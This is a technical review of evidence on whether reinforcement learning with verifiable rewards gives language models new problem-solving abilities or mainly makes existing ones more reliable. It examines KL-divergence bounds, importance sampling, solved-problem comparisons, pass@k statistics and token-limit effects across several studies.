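$$D(\text{RL}_A\,\|\,\text{base})=\log\frac{1}{q}+D(\text{RL}_A\,\|\,\text{base}_A)$$

The log(1/q) term on the right measures how rarely the base model uses the strategy, and the other term measures how differently the two models word it. That other term is a KL divergence, which is never negative, so q is at least exp(−D(RL_A‖base)).

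This bound can show that a strategy was reachable under the base model, but not that it was unreachable. If the RL model's responses with a certain strategy have a restricted divergence of 5, the base model uses that strategy at least once in about 150 samples, so the strategy was clearly reachable. If the divergence is 18.35, the base model might use the strategy once in 93 million responses and word it just as the RL model does. It might also use the strategy once in 200 responses, like base model B, with the other 13.05 coming from differences in wording.

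### Estimating it from RL samples

The obvious way to measure q is to sample the base model and count, but that takes far more than 1/q samples for a reasonable estimate. *Importance sampling* uses samples from a distribution in which the rare event is common and corrects for the difference. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) tested versions of this for events too rare to find by ordinary sampling. Here one would sample n responses from the RL model, pick out those that use the strategy, and weight each by how much less likely it is under the base model:

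$$\hat q=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[Y_i\text{ uses the strategy}]\;\frac{P_{\text{base}}(Y_i\mid x)}{P_{\text{RL}}(Y_i\mid x)}$$

Here the bold 1 equals 1 if the response uses the strategy and 0 if it doesn't. The estimate is correct on average, provided that any response using the strategy that is possible under the base model is also possible under the RL model. For example, if the RL model writes a response 30% of the time and the base model writes it once in a million times, the response gets a weight of one in 300,000. Multiplying that weight by 30% gives one in a million, which is the response's probability under the base model.

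In practice the estimate can be very noisy. Suppose there are only two ways to word the elimination argument:

| Wording | Base probability | RL probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 in a million | 30% | 0.0000033 |
| Long | 4 in a million | 0.1% | 0.004 |

The correct total is 5 in a million. About 30 of 100 RL samples will have the short wording, and there is a 90% chance that none will have the long one. If none does, the estimate is about 1 in a million, five times too low. If one does, its large weight raises the estimate to about 41 in a million, eight times too high. The estimates average out to the correct total over many runs, although almost every individual estimate is wrong.

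A run that misses the long wording also looks more reliable than one that finds it. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) proposes an effective sample size, which falls when a few weights dominate. It is 30 for the run that found only short responses and 1.2 for the run with one long response. Measuring the spread of the weights has the same problem. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that, for any tolerance, the estimated variance will probably fall below it by a sample size that depends only on the tolerance, however different the two distributions are. They suggest repeating the procedure many times and averaging the largest weight's share of the total in each run. In the example the average is about 12%, well above their suggested threshold of 1%. But they construct a case in which this check fails because the important response is too rare to appear even in the repeated runs.

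Beh and colleagues give the exact condition for the estimate to settle on the right value as problems get harder. The number of samples, n, must be much larger than p/q for a typical response that the base model writes when it uses the strategy. Here p is the response's probability among the base model's responses with that strategy, and q is its probability under the RL model. In the example, 80% of the base model's uses of the argument have the long wording, which has probability 0.001 under the RL model, so n must be well above 0.8/0.001 = 800.

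For RLVR this is a problem in practice, because the weights that matter most belong to the base model's own correct responses, which Nguyen and colleagues saw fade from the RL model's output during training. An estimate from a modest number of RL samples will usually be too low and will make the strategy look newer than it was. If the RL model writes a single fixed solution, as in the experiment with 16 identical proofs, the estimate includes only that solution. Top-p sampling excludes some of the base model's wordings altogether, so drawing more samples can't correct the estimate. Someone also has to decide which responses use the strategy, and the error from misclassifying them can easily be larger than a small q.

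### Prefixes and causes

A high token probability means that the base model, given the RL response up to that point, would probably continue it in the same way. It is not evidence that the base model would have reached that point on its own.

A response can look typical on a perplexity test even if the model would almost never begin it on its own. Wang and colleagues retrained Olmo-3-7B from an earlier checkpoint on 10 billion tokens of its own training data, with the word "okay" replaced by "chicken" throughout. The probability of "Okay" in the opening fell from 0.15 to about 1 in 2 million. When they supplied the word, the model still reasoned through the problems and solved 38.3% of MATH-500. Apart from the opening, these responses would look entirely typical on a perplexity test.

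The opening "Chicken" now worked nearly as well, reaching 37.2% accuracy, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited data. The edit made one path to the reasoning almost unreachable and opened another, so judging only the responses that begin with "Okay" would get the strategy wrong.

Comparing likelihoods under two finished models also gives no evidence about what turned one into the other. On MATH-500, Wu, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its accuracy still rose noticeably. The overlap between responses before and after training was 0.60, slightly more than the 0.56 with correct rewards. The similarity between the RL model's responses and the base model's therefore would not have shown which kind of reward was used.

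The proposed explanation is based on GRPO's limit on the size of each step, typically 1.2 times the old probability. For a token with a probability of 0.85, this limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach. Random rewards push the token up and down about equally, but the limit blocks only downward changes, so likely tokens tend to become more likely. If the model has memorised the answers, this helps it recite them. On the random arithmetic problems, where there was nothing to recite, only correct rewards led to steady improvement. The trained model's average reward on these problems exceeded the best of 16 samples from the starting model, although 16 is a small number of attempts.

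Testing whether a base model's starting probabilities affect what RLVR achieves requires an experiment that changes them. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) fine-tunes copies of a base model either towards a target behaviour or away from it, then gives all the copies the same RL training. This is a fairer test of the starting probability than any score computed after RL. One of the paper's tasks is to produce an exact string of tokens, so the starting probability can be calculated directly. Another is a combinatorial problem with the answer 117, for which 128 samples give an estimate of how often the base model is right.

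## Which problems each model solves

Perplexity and KL divergence both depend on how a solution is worded. Yue and colleagues also made a comparison that ignores wording. They found each model's *solved set*, the problems it answers correctly at least once in many samples, and checked whether the RL model's set includes any problem missing from the base model's.

### Two lists compared

The mathematics comparison used the same pair of models as the perplexity test, Qwen2.5-7B-Base and its SimpleRL-Zoo version, on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. For code, the base model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, which Alibaba had already instruction-tuned. The RL model, CodeR1-Zero, was trained from it for 832 steps on 12,000 programming problems. The lists for this pair cover problems 400 to 450 of LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems.

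| Test | Both models | Base model only | RL model only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 19 | 4 | 0 |
| LiveCodeBench, problems 400–450 | 19 | 4 | 1 |

The base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems (77%). The RL model solved 19 (63%), all of which the base model also solved. On the code problems, the base model solved 23 and the RL model 20, and problem 430 was the only one that the RL model alone solved. For their pass@k curves, Yue and colleagues drew 1,024 responses per problem on AIME 2024 and 128 on MATH-500. They do not give a sample count for the lists of solved problems, but the AIME list presumably comes from the same 1,024 responses.

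Yue and colleagues call the relationship between the lists "approximate", but in their summary they write that the problems the RL model solves "are also solvable by the base model". Another experiment in their paper doesn't fit that stronger claim. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with six different RL algorithms on 2,000 competition problems and measured pass@256 on MATH-500. The base model solved 481 of the 500 problems, and the six RL models solved between 482 and 487. Each RL model therefore solved at least one of the 19 problems that the base model missed, and the best solved at least six of them.

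### Gains at the top, losses at the bottom

To see why average accuracy rose, Yue and colleagues grouped the Minerva problems by the share of Qwen2.5-7B's responses that were correct, before and after RLVR. After training, more problems had an accuracy near 1.0 and fewer had an accuracy of 0.1 or 0.2, but more also had an accuracy of exactly 0. They conclude that the average rose because the model became more reliable on problems it could already solve, and that RLVR made some other problems unsolvable.

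A histogram shows only how many problems have each accuracy, so it can't rule out newly solved problems. If ten problems left the bar at 0 and fifteen others joined it, the bar would grow by five, and the ten newly solved problems wouldn't show. The bar at 0 also includes problems that the model could still solve with more samples. Suppose RLVR lowers the success rate on a problem from 2% to 0.5%. The problem is still solvable, but the chance of no success in 128 samples rises from 8% to 53%.

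The losses themselves look real, because they grow with training. Yue and colleagues tracked a GRPO run on the 2,000 competition problems, on 821 held-out problems from the same source, and on MATH-500:

| Model | Training problems, pass@1 / pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 / pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 / pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.9% / 67.2% | 10.2% / 69.1% | 34.5% / 96.2% |
| 150 steps | 26.1% / 66.3% | 25.1% / 68.3% | 74.4% / 97.2% |
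| 300 steps | 33.6% / 65.3% | 27.1% / 66.6% | 75.4% / 96.0% |
| 450 steps | 42.5% / 64.3% | 28.3% / 63.9% | 76.3% / 95.4% |

Pass@256 fell even on the training problems, where pass@1 more than quadrupled. On MATH-500, pass@256 rose at first and later dropped below the base model's level. If Yue and colleagues had compared which MATH-500 problems each model solved, they would have found a small net gain after 150 steps and a small net loss after 450.

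### Right answers from wrong reasoning

With 1,024 tries per problem, a random guesser would get the right answer at least once on about 19 of the 30 AIME problems, as many as the RL model did. Real models don't guess uniformly, but the number of problems solved is weak evidence of reasoning when each problem gets this many tries.

Luck can also favour the base model. Suppose neither model can solve a problem. The base model's guesses are spread evenly over 300 plausible numbers, one of which is correct, so at least one of 1,024 samples will be correct 97% of the time. The RL model gives one particular wrong answer in 99% of its responses and spreads the rest evenly over the same 300 numbers, so its chance of at least one correct sample is about 3%. The problem would then appear in the base model's solved set but not the RL model's, wrongly suggesting that RLVR had removed an ability.

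Yue and colleagues responded to the guessing problem by redrawing the AIME pass@k curves on a filtered set of 18 of the 30 problems. Filtering can remove problems whose answers are unusually easy to guess, but 1,024 blind guesses would still have a 64% chance of including the correct answer to any remaining problem.

Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest successes, on problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, each model had 25 such problems. The base model had at least one response with correct reasoning on 24 of its 25, and the RL model on 23. On AIME 2024, the base model had seven such problems. Yue and colleagues set one aside as ambiguous and found correct reasoning on five of the other six. The RL model had six such problems, and they found correct reasoning on four.

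If the AIME checks cover the same samples as the lists, and all the more frequent successes are genuine, the number of problems solved falls from 23 to 21 or 22 for the base model and from 19 to 17 for the RL model. The base model may then no longer solve every problem that the RL model solves, because the RL model may have properly solved the problem that the base model got right only by luck.

Yue and colleagues also print two base-model responses to hard AIME problems, which they picked by hand from 2,048 samples. One counts the ways to fill a grid with digits and reaches the correct answer, 45, by a sound argument. The other is labelled correct but contains two errors. The problem concerns 900 residents who each own one or more of four things, and asks how many own all four. After two failed attempts, the response sets up the right equation:

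$$900 = (195+367+562+900) - 437 - 2\times 234 - 3X$$

The bracket adds up to 2,024, but the response gives 1,924. It also gives 437 + 2 × 234 as 805 instead of 905. The two errors of 100 cancel, so the response reaches the correct answer, X = 73. With only one of the errors, X wouldn't be a whole number. Picking out the successes from thousands of samples will turn up some with errors like these. The response is good evidence that the base model knew the method but poor evidence that it could carry it out correctly.

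Guessing hardly affects the LiveCodeBench comparison, so the one problem that only the RL model solved there is more informative than any single AIME problem.

### Would any two models nest like this?

If the RL model's 19 AIME problems were a random pick from the 30, the chance that all 19 would fall among the base model's 23 is

$$\binom{23}{19}\Big/\binom{30}{19}\approx \frac{1}{6{,}200}$$

So the overlap isn't a coincidence, but there is an explanation that doesn't involve RLVR. Some problems are harder than others for almost every model. If the order of difficulty were exactly the same for two unrelated models, one might solve the 19 easiest problems and the other the 23 easiest, and the second would then solve every problem the first did.

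Models seem to fail on many of the same problems. *MATH-Beyond* (2025), a benchmark of mathematics problems meant to test whether RL can go beyond the base model, reports that each of eleven starting models left between 99 and 158 problems unsolved after 1,024 samples. All eleven failed on the same 41 problems. If the models' failures were unrelated, they would have shared at most about ten. Eight of the eleven are Qwen models or distilled versions of them, so a common origin probably explains some of the overlap. The other three are two OLMo models and a Llama model.

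The experiment lacks a control pair, such as Qwen2.5-7B and an unrelated model of similar strength. If the unrelated model solved 19 problems and 18 or 19 of them were among the 23 the Qwen model solved, the nesting would be no evidence that the RL model's solutions came from its base. If only 14 were, the RL model's closer match would be some evidence that they did. Yue and colleagues also ran LLaMA-3.1-8B in their mathematics experiments, so they could probably make this comparison without training another model.

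The evidence that the base model solves more problems than the RL model is weaker than the evidence that the two models solve mostly the same ones. On AIME, four problems were solved only by the base model and none only by the RL model. If each of the four had been equally likely to be solved by either model alone, the base model would have solved all four one time in 16. Including the code problems makes the split eight to one, which would happen by chance only about one time in 50. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found the same pattern when it compared a base model with three RL-trained versions on AIME 2026, using 32 samples per problem. All three versions beat the base model at small k, but at k = 32 the base model and one RL-trained version each solved 11 of the 30 problems, while the other two solved nine and eight. Those gaps of two or three problems, or 7 to 10 percentage points,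 could easily close in a second round of sampling.

### What zero successes can rule out

A problem stays off the base model's list if all n samples are wrong. Setting the chance of that, (1 − s)ⁿ, to 5% gives the highest success rate s that is still plausible at 95% confidence. Because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3, the result is close to

$$s \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Samples, all wrong | Success rate could still be as high as | Or about |
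|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17% | 1 in 6 |
| 64 | 4.6% | 1 in 22 |
| 256 | 1.2% | 1 in 86 |
| 1,024 | 0.29% | 1 in 340 |

If a model fails a problem in all 16 samples, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is 17%, while the shortcut 3/n gives 19%. The two are nearly the same for larger numbers of samples. A model that fails 16 times in a row may still succeed about one time in six, so 16 failures are weak evidence that it can't solve the problem.

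*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows how many apparent discoveries can disappear when the starting model is sampled more. It applies the same test to on-policy distillation instead of RLVR. In this method, a model writes its own responses and is trained on a teacher model's token probabilities. With 256 samples on each of the 90 AIME problems from 2024 to 2026, the trained models appeared to solve some problems that the starting model couldn't. After another 768 samples on each of these problems, for 1,024 in total, the starting model solved seven of them. This is what one would expect for success rates of a few in a thousand. At a rate of 0.3%, 256 samples miss a problem 46% of the time, and another 768 find a correct answer 90% of the time.

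The audit also included a manual review, which removed invalid derivations and restored correct solutions that the automatic checker had rejected. However, the audit gave extra samples only to the starting model, and only on problems that the trained model alone had solved. These samples can only shorten the list of newly solved problems. A fair test would also give the trained model more samples on the problems it appears to have lost the ability to solve.

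The same limit applies to evidence against nesting. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) applied RL to a 7-billion-parameter model already distilled from DeepSeek-R1's responses. After RL, the model solved 30 problems in version 5 of LiveCodeBench and 23 in version 6 that the starting model had failed in all 64 attempts. It also solved three more AIME 2024 problems. The code results can't be lucky guesses, and they are far more numerous than Yue and colleagues' single exception. But a model that fails a problem 64 times could still have a 4.6% success rate on it. If the starting model's success rate were 2% on every problem, it would fail all 64 attempts on 27% of them. It would probably solve some of the 30 and 23 problems if given 1,024 attempts, though how many is uncertain. Yang took this kind of retest much further on twenty released models and found that models rarely solved problems after RL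 that their base models couldn't.

### Twenty-nine problems that RL fixed

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, started from problems that RL had visibly fixed. They had Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B answer GSM8K problems by greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token and so gives one fixed answer per problem. Then they picked out the 29 problems that the base model got wrong this way and the RL model got right, and sampled the base model 64 times on each:

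| Samples (k) | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's pass@k on the 29 problems | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

The base model solved all 29 problems within 64 samples. Du and colleagues conclude that here RL mostly made successful solutions more frequent. That is convincing for these problems, but the test was easy because the base model already solved them almost a quarter of the time on a single attempt, so they were well within its ability. The problems also varied in difficulty. If each had a success rate of 23.5%, 16 samples would have solved nearly 99% of them, but the observed figure was 91%.

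Their study also shows that the checker can make a base model look less capable than it is. The reward in their RL training required the answer to appear inside a prescribed wrapper. In a 600-step run on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, accuracy rose from 5.0% to 17.5% when answers without the wrapper were marked wrong. When Du and colleagues ignored the format, it rose from 27.5% to 30.8%, a change well within the uncertainty of the test. In one example, the base model correctly gets 7 but leaves off the wrapper, and the RL model does essentially the same arithmetic and adds it. A strict checker would count this as a problem that only the RL model solved.

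The change also shows up in the model's internal activity. Du and colleagues trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks this activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained one autoencoder on the base model and all the RL checkpoints together, so that each feature meant the same thing throughout. The features that RL strengthened most respond to things like arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the start of a new reasoning step. Artificially strengthening these features in the base model raised its accuracy when the wrapper was required from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the RL model's.

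This supports elicitation for short training runs, with two qualifications. In the longer run, another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% when answers were scored without regard to format, so better formatting can't explain the gain. The 29-problem test used a different base model, so we don't know whether this run's base model could have solved the problems behind the gain with 64 samples. Du and colleagues also found a set of features that the RL model's arithmetic depends on. Suppressing them cut its GSM8K accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2%, but activating them in the base model recovered only 6 points of a gain of about 34. Adding a fixed boost to the base model therefore doesn't reproduce everything RL does.

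### The coverage wall

Qin, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, looked for newly solved problems in both the training and test data. They used GRPO to train instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on MATH, the collection that MATH-500 comes from. Before and after training, they sampled 64 responses per test problem at temperatures from 0 to 1.2, and repeated this with five random seeds. They then compared the models before and after training, each at its own best temperature, because a single fixed temperature could favor one of them.

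GRPO did not significantly raise the number of problems the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved within 64 samples. Its effect on each problem varied with the model's success rate before training. On a subset of the training problems, the largest gains were on those with a rate of about 40%, which rose by 45 percentage points. On the test problems, the largest gains were around 35 points, on those with a rate of about 60%. Of the problems the model never solved before training, it solved two in the training subset and none in the test set after GRPO. Qin and colleagues call this barrier to solving new problems a *coverage wall*.

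Qin and colleagues define coverage as the limit of pass@k as k goes to infinity. Taken literally, that limit is 100% for any model that samples without truncation. Their experiment measures only what a model can solve in 64 samples. They chose 64 for practical reasons, but their curve for the 1.5-billion-parameter model rises by roughly the same amount each time k doubles, with no sign of flattening. All three models finished training within 100 steps, and Qin and colleagues say that larger models and more data might give different results.

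MATH-500 may also be the wrong place to look for new strategies, because few of its problems require one that the base model lacks. Qin and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to compare the responses with the steps of the official solution. Even the smallest model tested had the right plan for most problems but made mistakes carrying it out, and GRPO improved execution much more than planning. If a model knows the method but makes mistakes, at least one of 64 attempts will often avoid serious ones, so the problem counts as solved before RL begins.

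To find out when RL increases coverage, Qin and colleagues built an artificial task in which a small transformer must work out a sequence of actions from a coded question and apply it to a starting state. GRPO again improved reliability far more than coverage. But pass@128 rose further when they removed misleading cues from the pretraining data, reduced the number of possible actions, or used four times as much RL data. In this setting, what the model learned from some problems could help it solve others it had not solved before. Qin and colleagues caution that their task has few possible states, so random sampling can find a solution more easily than it would on mathematics problems, let alone on tasks where the base model's success rate is close to zero.

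## Twenty released models checked for problems their base cannot solve

Most of the solved-set comparisons so far used one or a few pairs of models, and some used as few as 30 problems. Yang took twenty RL models that other groups had released, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and compared each with the model its RLVR training started from. The seven base models were all already reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. DeepSeek distilled four of them from R1, two are from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, and the seventh is OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B, which had been fine-tuned without RL.

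Each model wrote eight responses per problem at temperature 0.6. The main problem sets were 300 physics problems and MATH-500, and Yang added harder sets of each kind as checks. Yang scored the responses at *token limits* (maximum response lengths) of 4k, 8k and 16k, at the limit from each model's own RL training, and at the next step above that limit. A response that hits the limit before giving an answer scores nothing, however good its reasoning.

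### Splitting an accuracy gain into three parts

Pass@1 under a token limit is the share of responses that finish, $f$, times the share of finished responses that are correct, $c$. A change in pass@1 then splits exactly into two terms:

$$\Delta\,\text{pass@1}=\underbrace{(f_{\text{RL}}-f_{\text{base}})\,c_{\text{RL}}}_{\text{finishing}}+\underbrace{f_{\text{base}}\,(c_{\text{RL}}-c_{\text{base}})}_{\text{reliability}}$$

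Suppose a base model finishes half its responses and gets 60% of those right, for an accuracy of 30%. The RL model finishes 90% and gets 70% of those right, for 63%. Finishing more often accounts for 28 of the 33 points gained (0.4 × 0.7), and greater reliability on finished responses accounts for the other 5 (0.5 × 0.1). The formula counts the 4 points that need both improvements (0.4 × 0.1) as part of finishing. Counting them as part of reliability instead would make the split 24 and 9.

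The third part, *reach*, covers problems that the base model seems unable to solve. Let $U$ be the problems on which the base model finished all eight responses and got every one wrong, and $U'$ the problems on which the RL model did the same. Yang adds up the RL model's success rates on $U$, subtracts the base model's success rates on $U'$, and divides by the number of problems $n$:

$$\text{reach}=\frac{1}{n}\Big(\sum_{q\in U}\text{pass@1}_{\text{RL}}(q)-\sum_{q\in U'}\text{pass@1}_{\text{base}}(q)\Big)$$

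Yang subtracts the first sum from the other two parts and adds the second back to reliability, so the three parts still add up to the total gain.

The subtraction is there because eight failures can be bad luck. Three invented cases, each with 100 problems and no unfinished responses, show what it does:

| Case | RL model's points on $U$ | Base model's points on $U'$ | Net reach |
|---|---|---|---|
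| Both models solve every problem 10% of the time | 4.3 | 4.3 | 0 |
| On every problem, the base succeeds 2% of the time and the RL model 10% | 8.5 | 0.9 | 7.6 |
| RL solves 5 problems 60% of the time that the base never solves, and the base does the same on 5 others | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |

In the first case the models are equally good. The RL model seems to gain 4.3 points on problems "beyond" the base, but the base model seems to gain just as much on problems beyond the RL model, so these gains cancel.

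The second case gives a large net reach, although the base model would solve nearly all of these problems in 200 samples. Net reach therefore also includes the effect of ordinary reweighting of rare successes, and a value near zero means that RLVR did little even of that. In the third case, real gains and losses cancel just as lucky ones do, so a net reach of zero doesn't rule out new abilities. Checking for them requires examining the individual problems that only the RL model solved.

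### The token limit

With limits of 4k and 8k tokens, the base models finished only 12% to 65% of their physics responses. Changes in how often responses finished accounted for 82% of the change in accuracy across physics and MATH-500 combined. The training reward would produce this effect, because an unfinished response earns nothing and RLVR therefore favours responses that fit within a short limit.

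Yang tested whether the base models lacked knowledge or just needed more tokens. The test used half of the samples to pick problems on which the RL model finished more often and scored higher, and the other half to score both models on those problems. On the problems picked with a 4k-token limit, the RL models scored 68% and the base models 44%, but the base models scored 80% when given 64k tokens. On the problems picked with an 8k-token limit, the RL models scored 65% and the base models 38%, which rose to 59% with 64k tokens.

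For sixteen of the twenty RL models, the base already finished at least 93% of its physics responses within the token limit used in training. These models gained an average of 3.2 points on physics from reliability and 0.2 from finishing more responses. The other four gained an average of 7.8 points from finishing more responses and 0.2 from reliability. Testing an RL model below its training limit can also make it look worse than it is. Three models trained with limits of 24k tokens or more scored below their bases on physics at 16k, but not at their training limits.

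In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) show how much the token limit can affect the comparison between a base model and its RL-trained version. They used RL to train Qwen3.5-4B on competition mathematics with a limit of 4k tokens, then tested it on the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025. The RL model's average accuracy was 34.8 points above the base model's at 4k tokens, but 30.2 points below it at 64k. Every base response ran out of tokens at 4k, compared with only 7% at 64k. Making the base model stop and answer at 4k raised its accuracy by only 8.9 points, so it usually needed the extra reasoning on these problems.

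The RL model averaged about 5,000 tokens even when it could use 64,000. When Zavidnyi and colleagues deleted its answer and made it continue, its accuracy at 64,000 tokens didn't change. RLVR had apparently taught the model to stop early and also reduced its ability to benefit from longer reasoning.

Comparisons of pass@k have the same problem. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) concludes that most reported crossovers, where a base model overtakes its RL model at large k, aren't statistically established at limits of 3k to 16k tokens, partly because truncation affects the two models unequally. On 1,060 new competition problems with a 32k limit, the crossover held up for two 1.5-billion-parameter models and was absent for two 7-billion-parameter ones. The base model's lead at large k is therefore less general than the first experiments suggested.

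### Problems that only one model solved

For the eighteen RL models with up to 7 billion parameters, tested on physics at 16k tokens, the base models solved 85% of the problems their RL models solved, and the RL models solved 83% of the problems their bases solved. The overlap is looser than in Yue and colleagues' lists, and neither model's set of solved problems contains the other's, but chance affects which problems are solved much more with eight samples than with 1,024.

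The set of problems a model solves varies between runs. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) selected problems by their measured difficulty in two independent evaluations with identical settings. Of the problems selected in at least one evaluation, only 88% were selected in both. Raising the token limit from 1,024 to 5,120 changed the set no more than a rerun did, but only about 10% of responses had reached the shorter limit.

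Yang compared 18 RL models with their base models on 300 problems, making 5,400 comparisons. Only the RL model succeeded in 392 of them, and only the base model in 457. In about two thirds of these 849 cases, the failing model ran out of tokens in at least one of its eight responses. In the rest, the failing model finished all eight and got them all wrong. This was the base model in 128 cases and the RL model in 153.

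Yang followed up the 121 of the 128 that came from four of the base models. With 56 more samples per problem, the base models solved 87 of them, including 12 of the 18 that the RL model had solved in at least half of its samples. For the remaining 34, Yang generated and read new responses from both models. In 22 cases the RL model's lone success did not reappear, and in nine the answers differed only in form, since a strict checker can reject 0.000225 g when the reference answer is 0.225 mg. Only three were real differences in physics. Yang also read 23 cases at the models' training limits, without resampling them, and found two more real differences, for a total of five out of 144.

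The three surviving cases are not proof of a new ability either, since 64 failures still allow a success rate of up to 4.6%. The check was also uneven, because only the base models got 56 extra samples. A separate test treated both sides equally, giving each model 24 further samples on problems that the other had failed eight times. The RL models solved 23% of the problems their bases had failed, and the base models solved 27% of those the RL models had failed.

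### Net reach on harder problems

The main physics set could have failed to reveal new abilities. Yang had kept only problems that another model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, solved at least sometimes, which removed many of the hardest ones. Physics also made up at most about 1% of the RL training data for nearly all the models whose data mix is disclosed, so a strategy learned from mathematics might not show up on physics problems. Yang therefore added 671 unfiltered physics problems, most of them harder, and 276 problems from 2025 and 2026 mathematics contests.

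| Problem set | Problems | Net reach at the training limit, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Physics, filtered | 300 | −0.7 to +1.3 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | −0.3 to +0.5 |
| Physics, unfiltered | 671 | −0.6 to +1.8 |
| Competition mathematics | 276 | −0.2 to +2.1 |

AceReason-Nemotron-14B had the highest reach, 2.1 points, and its total gain on the competition problems was 13.5 points. Gains were small on the unfiltered physics set. QuestA, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, gained 3.0 points there, and 1.8 of them were reach. Reach was therefore small in absolute terms for every model, but it made up more than half of QuestA's gain on the physics set.

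QuestA's training prompts contained part of a worked solution, so it does not show that RLVR can discover something unaided. KnowRL, the model with the next-highest reach, had hints in most of its prompts and trained on the same problems. In 19 cases across the two models, the trained model solved a problem in at least four of eight samples and the base model never solved it. After a language model compared the answers with the official ones, 13 of the 19 cases remained.

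Resampling on the unfiltered set also favored the RL models. At first, there were 448 cases where only the RL model in a pair solved a problem and 289 where only the base model did. The failing model then got 24 more samples, and the model that had solved the problem had to succeed again on new samples. This left 162 cases for the RL models and 70 for the base models. The difference of 92 is about five problems per pair of models, out of 671. This is the study's best evidence that RLVR adds solvable problems at a given number of samples, but the difference could still come from the second invented case, in which RLVR makes rare successes more common.

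A bigger reason for caution is that distillation had already exposed the twenty models' bases to long reasoning from stronger models, so the bases may already have had some of the strategies that RLVR could have taught. Low reach here therefore doesn't show what happens when RLVR starts from a model trained only to predict text, as with R1-Zero.

Yang also tried to teach missing knowledge directly in a small run on Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. Inserting a teacher's correct solutions into groups where every response had failed raised the share of those problems the model fully solved from 12% to 59%, but scores on held-out problems ended 5 points below those of plain RLVR. In another test, repeated training on 60 hard problems raised their success rate from 10% to 28%, while 293 other hard problems didn't improve. These runs lasted at most 60 updates, and each variant ran only once, so they are weak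 evidence about training at full scale.

### Steps that the base model lacks

Counting solved problems doesn't show how a model got the answers. Yang took 143 pairs of responses in which the RL model was right and the base model wrong, and had a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, look for reasoning steps present in one response but not the other. Claude was not told which model had written which response.

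In 80 pairs it reported a step that only the RL response had, and in 71 pairs a step that only the base response had. Looking only for steps unique to the RL response would have made them seem like new knowledge, because a wrong solution almost always lacks something that a right one contains. Yang then checked the reported steps in 50 randomly chosen pairs, again without knowing which response came from which model. Of the claims Yang could settle, 10 of 26 were correct for the RL model and 9 of 19 for the base model.

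The last stage was a search through four other responses by the base model to the same problem. The search found nine of the ten confirmed RL steps. On physics, 49 of the 60 steps reported for the RL model turned up in the base model's responses, and 52 of the 62 steps reported for the base model turned up in the RL model's.

These finds are fairly convincing, but four responses are too few to conclude much when a step isn't found, since a step that appears in one response in five would be absent from all four 41% of the time. The evidence also rests heavily on one language model's reading. Yang's own check took about half an hour, and no human checked the individual finds.

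A more basic limitation is that the search would miss a strategy that combines familiar steps in a new way. A base model may write each step in some response but never put them all together in one. In a similar check, Yang examined problems that the base model got right in one to four of eight attempts, and found 26 on which a particular step decided the outcome. The base model's wrong responses contained that step every time, but in 17 cases the model didn't carry it through. This agrees with Qin and colleagues' finding that RLVR improves execution more than planning.

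### ProRL v2

One of the twenty belongs to a family that other researchers cite as a case of RL expanding what the base model can solve. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) report in *ProRL* that prolonged RL finds strategies their base model can't reach even with extensive sampling. NVIDIA reports continued gains in pass@1 and pass@k for ProRL v2. That model trained for a total of 3,000 steps on 136,000 tasks in mathematics, code, science and other areas, with a limit of 8k tokens.

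Setlur and Kumar, two researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, offer a reason to expect more from such training. They argue that RL only sharpens a model when token limits are short, the data is narrow and the reward is just right or wrong. ProRL v2's data was broad, but its token limit was short, and that limit dominates Yang's results for it:

| Problem set, at 8k tokens | Responses finished, base → RL | Finishing | Reliability | Net reach |
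|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, filtered | 45% → 99% | +20.3 | −2.6 | 0 |
| Physics, unfiltered | 32% → 99% | +13.7 | −2.5 | −0.4 |
| Competition mathematics | 20% → 89% | +22.7 | −5.5 | −0.1 |

The negative reliability values are partly an artefact of the RL model finishing harder problems that the base model doesn't, which lowers its average. On the filtered physics problems that both models usually finish, reliability rose by 2.3 points.

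The reach values could hardly have revealed a new ability, because a problem enters $U$ only if the base model finishes all eight responses and gets every answer wrong. At 8k tokens, only 11 of the 671 unfiltered physics problems and none of the competition problems met this condition. When Yang instead counted every filtered physics problem that the base model never got right, whether or not it finished its responses, ProRL v2's net reach rose from 0.1 to 6.7 points, out of a total gain of 17.7.

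The token limit again explains some of that. For ProRL v2 and two other models with short limits, Yang gave the base models 64k tokens on the 84 problems of this kind that the RL models had solved. The base models solved 37. On 31 others, they finished all eight responses and got every one wrong, and on five of those 31 the RL model was right at least half the time. ProRL v2 also accounts for two of the five real physics wins, so it shows more signs than most of the twenty of solving problems its base cannot, though the numbers are very small.

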